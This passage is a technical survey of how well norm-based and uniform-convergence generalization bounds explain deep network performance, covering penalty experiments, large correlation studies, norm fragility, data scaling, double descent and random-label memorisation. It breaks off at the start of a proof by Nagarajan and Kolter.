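| Network and dataset | Batch size | Test error, no penalty | Test error, weight decay | Test error, spectral penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet, CIFAR-10 | 64 | 10.2% | 10.3% | 9.6% |
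| VGGNet, CIFAR-10 | 4,096 | 14.2% | 13.7% | 11.5% |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-100 | 64 | 37.4% | 32.8% | 33.1% |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-100 | 4,096 | 40.3% | 38.2% | 36.0% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 64 | 32.5% | 28.2% | 29.1% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 4,096 | 36.1% | 32.9% | 30.3% |
| DenseNet, STL-10 | 64 | 27.6% | 27.7% | 26.5% |
| DenseNet, STL-10 | 4,096 | 31.4% | 31.1% | 30.3% |

The spectral penalty gave the lowest test error of the three in six of the eight settings, and weight decay did in the other two. The generalization gap often fell by more than the test error did. For the Network in Network with small batches, the gap fell from 23.1 percentage points without a penalty to 12.0 with weight decay and 9.0 with the spectral penalty. A gap can shrink because the training error rises, so the test error is a better measure of what a penalty achieved.

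Wei and Ma penalised the Jacobians. For each training image and chosen layer, their penalty uses the rate at which the margin changes with that layer's output. This rate is quick to compute because the margin is a single number, which makes the rate a vector. The penalty applies only when the vector's squared length exceeds 0.1. They did not penalise the sizes of the layer outputs, because the normalization layers already control them.

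On CIFAR-10, the penalty lowered the test error from 5.98% to 5.46% with a low learning rate, from 10.44% to 8.25% without data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training images), and from 6.20% to 5.57% with layer normalization in place of batch normalization. Each of these settings removes something that normally helps. The standard recipe reached 4.43% without the penalty, so the penalty recovered only part of the accuracy lost by using a worse recipe.

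The experiments with penalties show that the formulas can suggest useful changes to training besides adding more data. These experiments are weaker evidence that the complexity term explains generalization. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) point out two problems with testing a measure by penalising it. The penalty may make the loss harder to minimise, so a failed experiment is only weak evidence against the measure. The optimiser may also already tend to find networks with a low value of the measure, so adding the penalty may change nothing even if the measure matters. Researchers can't switch off this tendency to run a clean comparison.

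### Does a smaller term go with a smaller test error?

Jiang and colleagues tested whether networks with smaller complexity measures also had smaller generalization gaps. They varied seven settings that engineers commonly adjust: batch size, dropout (randomly switching off units during training), learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width. Three options for each gave 3⁷ = 2,187 convolutional networks, all trained on CIFAR-10. Including repeated runs and a second dataset, SVHN (photographs of house numbers), they trained more than 10,000 networks and computed about 40 measures on them.

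They stopped training each network when its cross-entropy loss reached 0.01 and discarded any that never did. If they had stopped after a fixed number of steps, some networks would have fitted the training data better than others, and the training loss alone could have predicted the generalization gap. More than 95% of the networks classified over 99% of the training images correctly, yet their generalization gaps varied widely.

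Jiang and colleagues scored each measure with Kendall's rank correlation, which compares every pair of networks. The score is the share of pairs in which the network with the larger measure also has the larger gap, minus the share in which it has the smaller gap. A perfect measure scores 1, an unrelated one about 0, and one that ranks every pair in the wrong order −1. The table gives the score over all pairs, and then over groups of networks that differ only in depth, dropout or learning rate.

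| Measure | All pairs | Depth only | Dropout only | Learning rate only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | −0.175 | −0.909 | 0 | 0 |
| Spectral-norm bound | −0.537 | −0.908 | −0.762 | −0.665 |
| Frobenius distance from initialization | −0.263 | 0.526 | −0.833 | −0.718 |
| Frobenius norm of the weights | 0.073 | 0.330 | −0.516 | 0.174 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.934 | 0.270 | 0.049 |
| Sharpness, relative to weight size | 0.484 | 0.824 | 0.148 | 0.762 |

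The spectral-norm bound, which is similar to the 2017 bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, did worst in this table. Its score of −0.537 means it put about 77% of pairs in the wrong order. Deeper networks had smaller gaps in this experiment, but each extra layer adds a factor to the product of norms. More dropout also reduced the gap while the norms went up. So training choices that helped the network made this complexity term larger.

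The distance from initialization also had a negative score, although Neyshabur and colleagues found that it shrinks as two-layer networks get wider. Jiang and colleagues checked whether weight decay was responsible, since it pulls weights towards zero rather than towards their starting values. The correlation was still negative among the networks trained without it.

The path norm did better. It is the square root of a sum over all paths from an input to an output, where each path contributes the product of its squared weights. Its score of 0.373 means that it ordered about 69% of pairs correctly. Much of this came from depth. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a measure based only on depth, with random guesses between networks of equal depth, would score 0.362. To correct for this, they also averaged the scores from groups of networks that differed in only one setting. The depth-only measure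 then scored 0.11 and the path norm 0.311. So the path norm contains some information beyond depth, though it was almost useless for predicting the effect of the learning rate.

Sharpness, the best measure in the table, depends on more than norms. It is based on how far the weights can move in the worst direction before the training error rises to 10%. It belongs with the PAC-Bayes bounds, which are not uniform over a class.

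Jiang and colleagues note that they studied only relatively small convolutional classifiers on two image datasets. Their networks also all had the same number of training examples, so the study did not test whether the measures respond correctly to more data. A correlation across settings does not prove cause either, because changing a setting can affect a measure and the gap separately. Still, the result rules out the simple reading of norm-based bounds that anything that lowers the term should be expected to lower the test error.

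### Averages can hide failures

A year later, Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues objected to the averaging (*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, 2020). They argue that a theory of generalization should work in all the situations it is meant to cover, so its worst failure matters more than its average. For example, a measure that is always right in nine kinds of experiment and always wrong in a tenth has an average error of only 10%, but anyone who relied on it in the tenth kind would make the wrong choice every time.

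They tested 24 measures on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, varying the learning rate, width, depth, number of training examples and dataset. Each test compared two settings that differed in only one of these, such as a depth of two and a depth of three. They trained ten networks with different random seeds for each setting, which gave 100 pairs per comparison, and checked whether the measure correctly predicted which network in each pair had the larger generalization gap. In total they evaluated more than 1.6 million pairs. They discarded comparisons in which the difference in the gap was too small to distinguish from random variation.

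Each of the 24 measures was wrong for every pair in at least one comparison, so none was better than chance in the worst case.

The failures depended on what was changed. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of changing the number of training examples, but many failed in most comparisons of depth. Width was hard to study because the networks were so overparameterised that changing it made almost no difference. Only 328 of the 4,000 width comparisons were kept. The norm-based measures did better than the others when the learning rate changed.

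This standard is severe because a single bad result among hundreds of comparisons gives a measure a score of zero. Dziugaite and colleagues themselves say that a useful theory must have a limited scope. They use the worst case to locate failures, then look for the range of experiments in which a measure can be trusted. Valle-Pérez and Louis take a middle position and argue that the right test of a measure depends on its use. For example, someone searching for a good architecture needs correct predictions about architectures and may not care about the optimiser.

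The two large studies also disagree in places. Jiang and colleagues found measures that predicted the effect of depth well on CIFAR-10, while Dziugaite and colleagues found none that did much better than chance on average. The studies used different networks, and most of those in the earlier study used dropout, but none in the later study did. Still, in both studies the path norm did well on average and the spectral measures did badly.

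Dziugaite and colleagues use a simple case to explain why a norm can predict test error without causing it. A support vector machine is a linear classifier that finds the shortest weight vector w for which every training example has a margin of at least 1. With high probability, its test error is at most of order ρ‖w‖/n, where ρ limits the length of the inputs, ‖w‖ is the length of w, and n is the number of training examples. But a linear classifier's predictions depend only on the direction of w, so doubling w after training doubles ρ‖w‖/n without changing the test error. The length of w is informative only because the training rule fixed the margin at 1, so that a short w means the two classes are far apart. Changing the training rule may break that connection.

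### The same predictions with different norms

Zhang and Louis (2025) argue in *Position* that many measures computed on trained networks are fragile, meaning that small changes to training can shift a measure greatly while barely affecting the network's performance.

Their main example is ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, which they trained on FashionMNIST (small grey images of clothing) with two optimisers. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum moves the weights along a running average of recent gradients, and Adam also adjusts the step size separately for each weight. With SGD and a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm was about 10⁵ for the smallest training sets and fell steadily as they added data. With Adam at the same learning rate, it fluctuated near 10⁻¹. When they lowered Adam's learning rate to 0.001, it was between 10⁵ and 10⁶. The path norm thus varied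 by about six orders of magnitude, while the test error barely changed. Dividing the path norm by the margin did not remove these differences.

The path norm also kept changing after the network had fitted every training image. With SGD it declined slowly from about 500, and with Adam it rose from about 0.01 to 1 over the course of training. Zhang and Louis suggest that the cross-entropy loss causes this, because it can always fall further if the scores grow, even when all the predictions are already right. Adam seems to amplify this growth more than SGD does.

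They also report exact figures for ResNet-50 trained on 10,000 MNIST images. When they kept the version of each network with the best cross-entropy, SGD gave a test error of 2.2% and a path norm of 2,980, while Adam gave 1.6% and 0.17. The smaller norm goes with the smaller error, but a 17,000-fold difference in the norm corresponds to only 0.6 percentage points of error. They then shuffled the pixels of the training and test images in different random ways, which destroys almost everything the network could learn. With SGD, the test error rose to 46% while the path norm fell to 117, so choosing between the two SGD networks by path norm would favour the one with the much higher test error.

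A tenfold or hundredfold change in the learning rate can even reverse a trend. Zhang and Louis made the problem harder by giving wrong labels to a growing share of 10,000 training images. As that share grew, the path norm fell with SGD at a learning rate of 0.001 but rose at 0.1.

The 10⁵ and 10⁻¹ are extremes, and most runs differ much less. To measure the typical spread, Zhang and Louis trained three architectures on two datasets with two optimisers, seven learning rates, two stopping rules and eight random seeds. They then compared runs whose test errors were within one percentage point of each other. In a typical pair, the path norms differed by a factor of about 3, and the distances from initialization by a factor of about 4. The products of the spectral norms differed by a typical factor of around 10²⁸ across the six combinations of architecture and dataset, but by a factor of only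 38 for the smallest network on CIFAR-10. The parameter count never differed, because training cannot change it. Zhang and Louis use it as an example of why stability alone does not make a measure good.

Zhang and Louis's theoretical argument concerns networks whose output stays the same when all the weights are multiplied by the same positive number. Many modern networks behave roughly like this because their normalization layers rescale the values that pass through them, which cancels any change in the size of the weights. Zhang and Louis prove that such a network can follow two different training schedules and make exactly the same predictions after every step, while its weights keep growing under only one of them. Their proof extends a 2019 result by Li and Arora.

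The idea is easiest to see without momentum or weight decay. If all the weights are multiplied by 10, the output and the loss stay the same. Moving a weight by a given amount then has a tenth of the effect, so the gradient is ten times smaller. An equivalent update has to be ten times larger, in proportion to the weights, so the learning rate must be 100 times larger. Repeatedly multiplying the weights by some factor, and the learning rate by its square, gives a copy of the original training run at a different scale.

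In the theorem, the original run uses a constant learning rate and constant weight decay. The copy uses a learning rate that grows exponentially and a different weight decay at each step. After t steps, the copy's weights are the original weights divided by αᵗ, where α is slightly below 1. With an ordinary learning rate of 0.1, momentum of 0.9 and weight decay of 0.0005, the theorem allows α = 0.9995. After 20,000 steps, the copy's weights are about 22,000 times larger than the original's, but the two networks make identical predictions and so have the same test error.

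Zhang and Louis trained a fully connected network, with normalization after each hidden layer, on MNIST. As they raised the growth rate, the path norm and several PAC-Bayes measures rose by many orders of magnitude, but the test error barely changed.

The rescaling argument rules out any measure that uses the raw size of the weights in such networks. Dividing by the margin does not help, since the scores do not grow with the weights. Jiang and colleagues avoided this problem by folding the batch normalization layers into the neighbouring weights before computing their measures. If the raw weights grow tenfold, the statistics that the layer divides by also grow tenfold, so the folded weights stay the same. Even with this fix, their spectral measures tended to be larger for networks that generalized better, the opposite of what a useful measure should show.

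One can also object that a good measure should react to the optimiser, since optimisers affect which network training finds. Valle-Pérez and Louis include differences between optimisation algorithms in their list of things that a theory of generalization should capture. Zhang and Louis accept this, but they criticise measures that vary widely while the predictions and the test error stay nearly the same. They respond to the objection that better versions of these measures already exist by reporting the same reversals in versions that account for margins and starting weights. They ask researchers who propose a new measure to report how it responds to changes in the optimiser, learning rate, dataset or length of training.

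### Which version of the claim survives

Training cannot reduce the complexity term when the architecture or a preset norm ball determines it. In bounds evaluated at the trained weights, training can change the term by orders of magnitude, and penalties based on parts of the term have lowered the test error in some experiments. Even for these bounds, a lower complexity term is not reliable evidence of a lower test error, so an engineer who changes the optimiser or adds a penalty still has to measure the error on held-out data to find out whether the change helped.

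## What more data does to the bound

Nearly all the complexity terms calculated so far have √n in the denominator. Halving such a term takes four times as many examples, and dividing it by ten takes a hundred times as many. A term that starts far above 1 therefore needs many times more data to fall below 1.

For the network with a million 32-bit weights, the term √(22.2 million / 2n) is 14.9 at n = 50,000 examples and falls to 0.1 at about 1.1 billion. For the five-layer network with Frobenius norms of 10 and a margin of 10, the term is about 22,400/√n, ignoring constants, and reaches 0.1 at about 50 billion examples. The table also includes Lei and Xie's bound for a two-layer network with a path norm of 10, which was already below 1.

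| Network and bound | Examples now | Value now | Examples for a value of 1 | Examples for a value of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A million weights, counting networks | 50,000 | 14.9 | 11 million | 1.1 billion |
| Five layers, norms with √depth, no constants | 60,000 | 91 | 500 million | 50 billion |
| The same, with constants | 60,000 | 297 | 5.3 billion | 530 billion |
| Two layers, path norm of 10, with constants | 13,007 | 0.44 | 2,500 | 250,000 |

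These figures assume that only n changes. That is correct for bounds based on weight counts or preset norm balls, but doubtful for a bound evaluated at the trained weights, since a network trained on 50 billion examples may not have the same norms as one trained on 60,000.

If each of the five norms grew as n^0.1, their product would grow as √n and cancel the √n in the denominator. As n grew from 60,000 to 50 billion examples, each norm would only have to rise from 10 to 39 for the term to stay at 91.

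*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), a thesis on deep learning theory, points out that norm-based bounds depend on the norms of the trained weights, which theorists cannot yet derive without training the network. Solving such a bound for the number of training examples, n, before training therefore requires guessing the norms.

Engineers who collect more data often train a larger network, which can also raise the norms. *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* (2026) examines two earlier bounds for transformers, the architecture behind most language models. These bounds seem to depend little on the network's size, but this holds only if certain norms of the weights stay fixed. In trained versions of the language model BERT, those norms grew with the hidden dimension, the transformer's equivalent of width.

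### Norms that grow with the training set

In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) trained fully connected networks with five layers and 1,024 units per layer on MNIST training sets of different sizes to see what happens to the norms. They used a batch size of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, and stopped training when 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10. With γ = 10, the training part of the bound is at most 1% for every network, so any large difference between bounds comes from the complexity term.

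As the training set size n grew, the test error fell roughly as n^−0.43, the distance from initialization grew at least as fast as n^0.4, and the product of the spectral norms grew about in proportion to n. Nagarajan and Kolter put these quantities into the 2017 bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, with distance measured from the starting weights, and a 2018 bound by Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues. Both bounds contain the product of spectral norms, and both grew about as n^0.68. Doubling the training set thus lowered the test error by about a quarter and raised the bounds by about 60%.

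The exponent can be roughly estimated from the bound's factors. The product of spectral norms contributes n, and the denominator contributes n^−0.5. The remaining factor depends on how far each matrix moved, divided by its spectral norm. The distance grows as n^0.4. If the product of five spectral norms grows as n, a typical norm grows as n^0.2, so the remaining factor also grows as n^0.2. Multiplying the three factors gives n^0.7.

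Nagarajan and Kolter checked several ways in which the result might be an artefact.

- **The margin.** A larger γ shrinks the complexity term, so they also set γ to the median margin on the training set. This makes the training part of the bound 50%, which gives up most of the guarantee. The median margin grew only as n^0.2, so the bounds still grew, as n^0.48.
- **The reference point.** Some point other than the starting weights might lie closer to all the trained networks. But when they trained two networks from the same starting weights on different samples, the distance between the two also grew with n. It grew even when the networks saw the same images in a different order.
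- **The loss.** The cause might be cross-entropy's incentive to keep raising the scores. With a squared loss, which has no such incentive, the distance from initialization still grew as n^0.35, while the test loss fell as n^−0.38.
- **The width.** The bounds grew as n^0.94 with 128 units per layer and as n^0.79 with 2,000.

With a larger batch size of 32 images per update, the bounds instead fell as n^−0.23, though the test error fell faster, as n^−0.44. Depth also affected the bounds, which barely changed with n for a network with one hidden layer of 50,000 units. The next table uses the fitted rates to show the effect of ten times more data.

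| Set-up | Bound is multiplied by | Test error is multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Five layers, batch size 1 | 4.8 | 0.37 |
| The same, using the median margin | 3.0 | 0.37 |
| Five layers, batch size 32 | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| One hidden layer | 0.86 | 0.45 |

Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that small batches make the updates noisier, which pushes the weights further from their starting point. With the training set fixed at 16,384 examples, increasing the batch size lowered the bounds by about two orders of magnitude, while the test error rose slightly. So the bounds can mislead about the effect of batch size as well as the amount of data.

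The bounds also grow with training set size outside MNIST. A Locus Lab blog post about the same research describes a task in which the two classes lie on concentric spheres in 100 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.2. The network had two layers with 1,000 hidden units and trained on between 256 and 16,384 points with a batch size of 1. Test error fell as the training set grew, but all three bounds on it rose.

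Bounds that count weights fall as 1/√n with the number of training examples n, whatever the optimiser does. Later bounds replaced the count with norms of the weights, which can grow with n, so more data may not tighten the bound. Nagarajan and Kolter attribute this problem to uniform convergence itself, and prove for some models that no uniform convergence bound can explain why they generalize.

Norms do not always grow, however. In the ResNet-50 experiments of Zhang and Louis, the path norm fell faster than the test error with SGD. With Adam, it fell by four orders of magnitude at a learning rate of 0.001 but had no steady trend at 0.01.

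Zhang and Louis connect this to one of their results on linear regression with more weights than examples, where many weight vectors fit the data exactly and the training method determines which one is found. Suppose the method finds the vector with the smallest ℓₚ norm, the p-th root of the sum of |w|ᵖ over the weights, with p between 1 and 2. As n grows, the ℓᵣ norm of that vector changes steadily if r is below 2(p − 1) and levels off if r is above it. For example, the sum of absolute weights (r = 1) levels off for p = 1.25 but keeps changing for p = 2. Whether a norm-based bound falls with n can therefore depend on the optimiser as much as on the choice of norm.

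### Noisy labels and kernel machines

Wrong labels can also make norms grow, even in models much simpler than deep networks. A kernel machine scores a new input by adding up its similarities to the training inputs, each multiplied by a learned weight. It is equivalent to a two-layer network with a fixed first layer. Its complexity is usually measured with a single norm, which is larger for functions that vary more sharply.

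Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018), in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, studied kernel machines that fit their training data perfectly even though some labels were wrong. They proved that with smooth kernels, such as the Gaussian, the norm must then exceed

A · exp( B · n^(1/k) )

where k is the number of input coordinates, and A and B are positive constants. The theorem requires a fixed share of the training examples to have a margin above some threshold, since otherwise one could shrink the norm by scaling the function down.

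The proof uses a uniform convergence bound to show how large the norm of a function that fits the training data perfectly must be. Because the labels are noisy, every function has a test loss of at least some positive amount. A function that fits every training label has zero training loss, so its generalization gap is at least that amount. But uniform convergence limits the gap for every function in a norm ball of radius R, and for a fixed R this limit shrinks as n grows. For large n, the ball can therefore contain a perfect fit only if its complexity grows in proportion to n. Since that complexity grows only as a power of ln R, the radius has to grow almost exponentially with n.

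Most bounds for kernel machines divide a power of the norm by a power of n, so they go to infinity as n grows. The theorem does not show how soon this happens, because the exponent n^(1/k) grows very slowly when k, the number of input coordinates, is large. For k = 50, a thousand times more data raises the exponent by only about 15%.

Belkin and colleagues trained classifiers on a synthetic task with 50 coordinates and two classes that are easy to separate. Changing 1% of the labels at random raised the norm of the trained classifier more than tenfold, but the test error stayed at about 1%, the lowest possible with that much noise. The norm also rose quickly with the number of training examples. On MNIST, adding 1% label noise raised the norm substantially and the test error by about one percentage point. Nagarajan and Kolter found that the norms of deep networks grew with the number of training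 examples even without added noise, so label noise is not the only cause.

### How fast the test error falls

The test error of a trained network often follows a power law, meaning it is roughly proportional to n^−α for some exponent α. Scaling laws are formulas that relate performance to the number of examples, model size or computation. The exponents that Nagarajan and Kolter measured, between 0.35 and 0.44, are a little below the exponent of 0.5 in a 1/√n bound. Halving the error takes five times as much data with an exponent of 0.43, and more than seven times as much with 0.35.

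The 1/√n rate is fairly close to what these experiments found, and even slightly optimistic. The bounds' main errors are in their starting value and, if they use trained norms, in the growth of the numerator. They also miss differences between tasks. Zhang and Louis trained ResNet-50 on growing samples of MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. Test error fell fastest on MNIST and slowest on CIFAR-10, while a standard PAC-Bayes measure computed from the trained weights had almost the same value and slope on all three.

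For some tasks the generalization gap shrinks far faster than 1/√n. *The Dynamics of Generalization in Deep Learning* (Yang and Chaudhari, 2025) gives an example with only two possible inputs, which are equally likely. They are perpendicular vectors of length 1, each with a fixed label. A linear predictor trained by gradient descent from zero fits both labels exactly if the training set contains both inputs. It fails only if all n examples are the same input, which has probability 2^−(n−1), so the average generalization gap is of order 2^−n.

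With 20 examples, 2^−n is about one in a million. For labels of +1 and −1, a norm-based bound that Yang and Chaudhari take from a 2019 paper by Arora and colleagues gives 2/√n, which is 0.45 with 20 examples. It would take four trillion examples for this bound to reach one in a million. The norm of the weights stays at √2 once both inputs have appeared, so the bound is loose only because it shrinks slowly as n grows. Techniques based on mutual information, which measure how much training depends on the particular examples, improve the rate to 1/n, which is still far slower than 2^−n.

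A different result suggests that 1/√n cannot be improved in general. Golestaneh, Taheri and Lederer (2024), in *How Many Samples Are Needed to Train a Deep Neural Network?*, suppose that an unknown deep ReLU network generates the data, with random noise added to its outputs. The sizes of its weights add up to no more than a fixed limit. They ask how well the best possible method can recover this network's outputs in the worst case, and prove that the average squared error is at least

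c · V · √( ln k / n )

where k is again the number of input coordinates, V depends on the depth and the limit on the weights, and c depends on the amount of noise. The argument goes as follows.

1. Find many networks in the class that all differ from each other by at least 2δ on average. Golestaneh and colleagues show that the logarithm of their number can be at least of order V²·ln k/δ².
2. A method with an error below δ could work out which of these networks produced the data.
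3. Because of the noise, n examples give only about nδ² units of information about which network it was. Fano's inequality, a result from information theory, says that this must be at least comparable to the logarithm from step 1.
4. Setting nδ² equal to V²·ln k/δ² gives a squared error δ² of order V·√(ln k/n).

If the squared error falls as 1/√n, cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as much data, compared with ten times as much for ordinary linear regression, where it falls as 1/n. Golestaneh and colleagues found rates close to 1/√n in experiments on regression and classification tasks, including some with convolutional networks.

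This is compatible with the two-input example, because the lower bound describes the hardest network in the class and the two-input task is very easy. Golestaneh and colleagues mention that others have reached rates near 1/n by adding strict assumptions about the network. A guarantee that falls faster than 1/√n therefore has to use facts about the task beyond the limits on the weights.

### When more data raises the test error

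More data can also make a network worse. In Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, the model has 1,000 weights and the data come from a true weight vector of length 1, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Gradient descent starts from zero and runs until it stops improving. With fewer than 1,000 examples, it finds the shortest weight vector that fits all of them exactly. The expected squared error, beyond the unavoidable noise, is approximately

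(1 − n/1000) + 0.01 · n/(1000 − n) for n below 1,000
0.01 · 1000/(n − 1000) for n above 1,000

| Examples | Error beyond the noise |
|---|---|
| 500 | 0.51 |
| 900 | 0.19 |
| 990 | 1.0 |
| 1,010 | 1.0 |
| 1,100 | 0.10 |
| 2,000 | 0.01 |

Going from 900 to 990 examples makes the error five times larger, which is as large as the error of a model that always predicts zero. As n grows, the error falls, rises to a peak and falls again, a pattern statisticians call sample-wise double descent.

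The first part of the formula for n below 1,000 is the error from what the model has not yet learned about the true weights, and it shrinks with every example. The second part comes from fitting the noise. With 500 examples, many weight vectors fit the data, including some with small weights. With nearly 1,000, the data leave little freedom in choosing the weights, and a new example points almost entirely in directions that earlier examples already cover. The model has to fit the new label, noise included, using the small part of the example that is new, which requires very large weights. *Provable More Data Hurt in High Dimensional Least Squares Estimator* (2020) uses confidence intervals for the error at different sample sizes to prove that, under certain assumptions, adding data can increase the error.

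A bound that counts the 1,000 weights would keep falling through the peak in test error, while a bound based on the trained norm would rise towards it, because the large weights that raise the norm also cause the error. So a growing norm sometimes does accompany a rising test error, although in the experiments of Nagarajan and Kolter the norms grew while the test error fell.

Deep networks can show the same pattern. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, trained transformers of different sizes to translate between languages. For some sizes, going from 4,000 to 18,000 training examples made the test loss worse. Test loss peaks when a model is only just large enough to fit its training data, and fitting more data takes a larger model. A model well past the peak with 4,000 examples can therefore be close to it with 18,000. According to OpenAI's *Deep double descent*,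 a summary of the same work, the peak is most prominent when some labels are wrong, and is otherwise small and easy to miss.

Ordinary training practice often removes the peak. In linear regression, a ridge penalty (weight decay) stops the weights from growing to fit the noise. *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (2020) reports that with the best penalty strength, test error falls steadily as n grows. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that double descent is not expected with early stopping, where training ends before the network fits the data completely. It also notes that the effect generally does not appear in scaling studies of language models or vision transformers.

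Diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise, behave differently. They train on many noisy copies of each image. Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, trained models with between 29,000 and 240 million weights on 512 to 8,192 small face photographs. In their theory, the test loss starts to rise when the number of weights is comparable to the number of images. It peaks when there are as many weights as noisy copies, then settles at a high level because the model has memorised its training images. Adding images therefore lets a model have more weights before it begins to memorise. A ridge penalty in the theory, and early stopping in the experiments, removed both the peak and the high plateau, and the largest models then did best.

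### Collecting more data as advice

The advice to collect more data is usually sound. Test error fell as the training set grew in every experiment of Nagarajan and Kolter, and the known exceptions occur mostly in a narrow range of model sizes and in training without regularization. But engineers knew that more data tends to help before they had any bounds, so the advice is useful only if it specifies how much to collect.

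The bounds give poor estimates of how much data a network needs. By the weight-count formula, a million-weight network needs 1.1 billion examples before its generalization gap is guaranteed to be below 10 percentage points, yet networks of that size can reach a gap of a few points on MNIST with 60,000. A measured learning curve is a better guide. An engineer can train a network on 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 images, measure the error on held-out images each time, and fit a power law. If the error is 4% at 10,000 images and the exponent is 0.43, reaching 2% will take about 50,000 images. The estimate can fail, for instance if wrong labels in the held-out images keep the measured error from falling further, but it is based on how the network behaves on the task.

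The bounds also treat all examples alike. In the case with two inputs, the first example of the second input removes all the error, and repeats add nothing. But each example lowers the 2/√n bound in the same way, whether its input is new or a repeat.

A more serious limit is that the theorem holds only if the training examples and the new inputs come from the same distribution. Suppose a network for recognising pedestrians has learned only from daytime photographs. Another million of these would lower the bound on its error in daylight, but the bound would still not apply to photographs taken at night. Adding night photographs would change the distribution the bound describes, but if they made up a tenth of the mixture, a guarantee of at most 3% error overall would still allow up to 30% error at night.

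## Whether uniform convergence can explain generalization

Nagarajan and Kolter found that weight norms grow with the size of the training set. They then proved that in some learning problems even the tightest uniform convergence bound is close to 1, although the trained model generalizes well. They were responding to a line of work that began three years earlier with an experiment on random labels.

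### Networks that memorise random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced every training label in standard image datasets with one drawn at random. They then trained ordinary networks on these data, using the same architectures and optimiser settings as for the true labels. Because random labels are unrelated to the images, a network can lower its training error only by memorising them. The table shows results without weight decay or data augmentation on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes.

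| Network | Weights | Test error, true labels | Training error, random labels | Test error, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 14.3% | 0.0% | 90.2% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 23.9% | 0.2% | 90.1% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 47.6% | 0.0% | 89.5% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 49.5% | 0.7% | 89.4% |

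Zhang and colleagues trained networks on random labels. The networks memorised almost every label, and their test error was about 90%, the same as guessing. Training took only a small constant factor longer than with the true labels. On ImageNet, with nearly 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network learned 95.2% of the random labels. Networks could also fit images made of random pixels. When the researchers randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all of them, and the test error rose steadily with the share that were random.

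Regularization did not explain the difference between true and random labels. With weight decay and dropout, the ImageNet network still learned 91.2% of the random labels, although the small AlexNet failed to fit random labels on CIFAR-10 when weight decay was on. With true labels, weight decay and random cropping together lowered the small Inception's test error only from 14.3% to 11.0%.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that memorising takes few weights. A two-layer ReLU network with 2n + k weights can produce any outputs on n different inputs with k coordinates. Their construction projects the inputs onto a line, in a direction that keeps them apart, and gives each input its own hidden unit, which switches on just before that input's position on the line. The first input activates only the first unit, the second activates the first two, and so on, so one can choose the output weights one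 at a time, each setting the output for one more input without changing the earlier outputs. For the CIFAR-10 images, which Zhang and colleagues cropped to 2,352 coordinates, this takes 102,352 weights, less than a tenth as many as the smallest network in the table has.

### What the experiment rules out

Rademacher complexity is roughly a measure of how well a class of models can fit random labels, so the experiment almost measures it directly. If a class of binary classifiers can get 99% of random labels right, its complexity is about 0.98, and the generalization theorem adds about that much to the training error. Zhang and colleagues used more than two labels, but they expect the same result with two, and conclude that the Rademacher complexity of many classes of networks is close to its maximum of 1.

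The problem extends to any complexity term that ignores the labels. On random labels, the small Inception has a generalization gap of 90 percentage points, so a valid bound must be at least that large. If the term depends only on the architecture, the training procedure and n, it is just as large for the true labels, where the gap is 14 points. Zhang and colleagues make a similar objection to uniform stability, which measures how much replacing one training example can change the result of training.

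But these arguments concern a class that includes every network that training could produce from any labels. A bound has to cover only the networks that training on real images with true labels can reach, which may be a small part of that class. For example, memorising random labels might require larger weights than fitting true ones. Many researchers therefore turned to bounds that use the norms and margins of the trained network.

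Zhang and colleagues already had evidence that a norm alone would not be enough to explain generalization. They fitted MNIST exactly with a linear method, using the solution with the smallest norm, and got a test error of 1.2% with a norm of about 220. When they applied a wavelet transform to the images before fitting, the test error fell to 0.6%, but the norm rose to 390.

### A theorem about the smallest useful class

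Nagarajan and Kolter make the class as small as uniform convergence allows. For a fixed distribution and training algorithm, they exclude a small share δ of training sets as atypical and keep only the classifiers that the algorithm learns from the rest. A smaller class would leave out classifiers that training could easily return, so no uniform convergence bound for this algorithm can be tighter.

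Their main example is a linear classifier whose inputs have a signal part and a noise part. The signal is 2y·u, where y is the label, +1 or −1, and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise has D independent normal coordinates, each with variance 32/D, where D is much larger than n. The classifier's weights start at zero, and one gradient step adds y times the input for each training example. The signal weights become 2n·u, and the noise weights become the sum of the training noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

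Take n = 1,000 and D = 1,000,000, and multiply each score by the correct label so that a positive result means a correct answer. The signal then contributes 2n·u · 2u = 4 to every score. The noise contribution depends on the input.

| Input | Signal | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New example | 4 | 0, give or take 1 | about 4 |
| Training example | 4 | 32, give or take 1 | about 36 |
| Training example with its noise flipped | 4 | −32, give or take 1 | about −28 |

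The noise in a new example is almost perpendicular to the noise stored in the weights, so it hardly changes the score, and the classifier gets only about 4 in 100,000 new examples wrong. Training examples score much higher because each added its own noise to the weights. Reversing the sign of the noise in the training examples makes the stored noise push their scores toward the wrong label, and the classifier gets every flipped example wrong. But Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the flipped training set is exactly as likely as the original.

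The proof uses this symmetry as follows.

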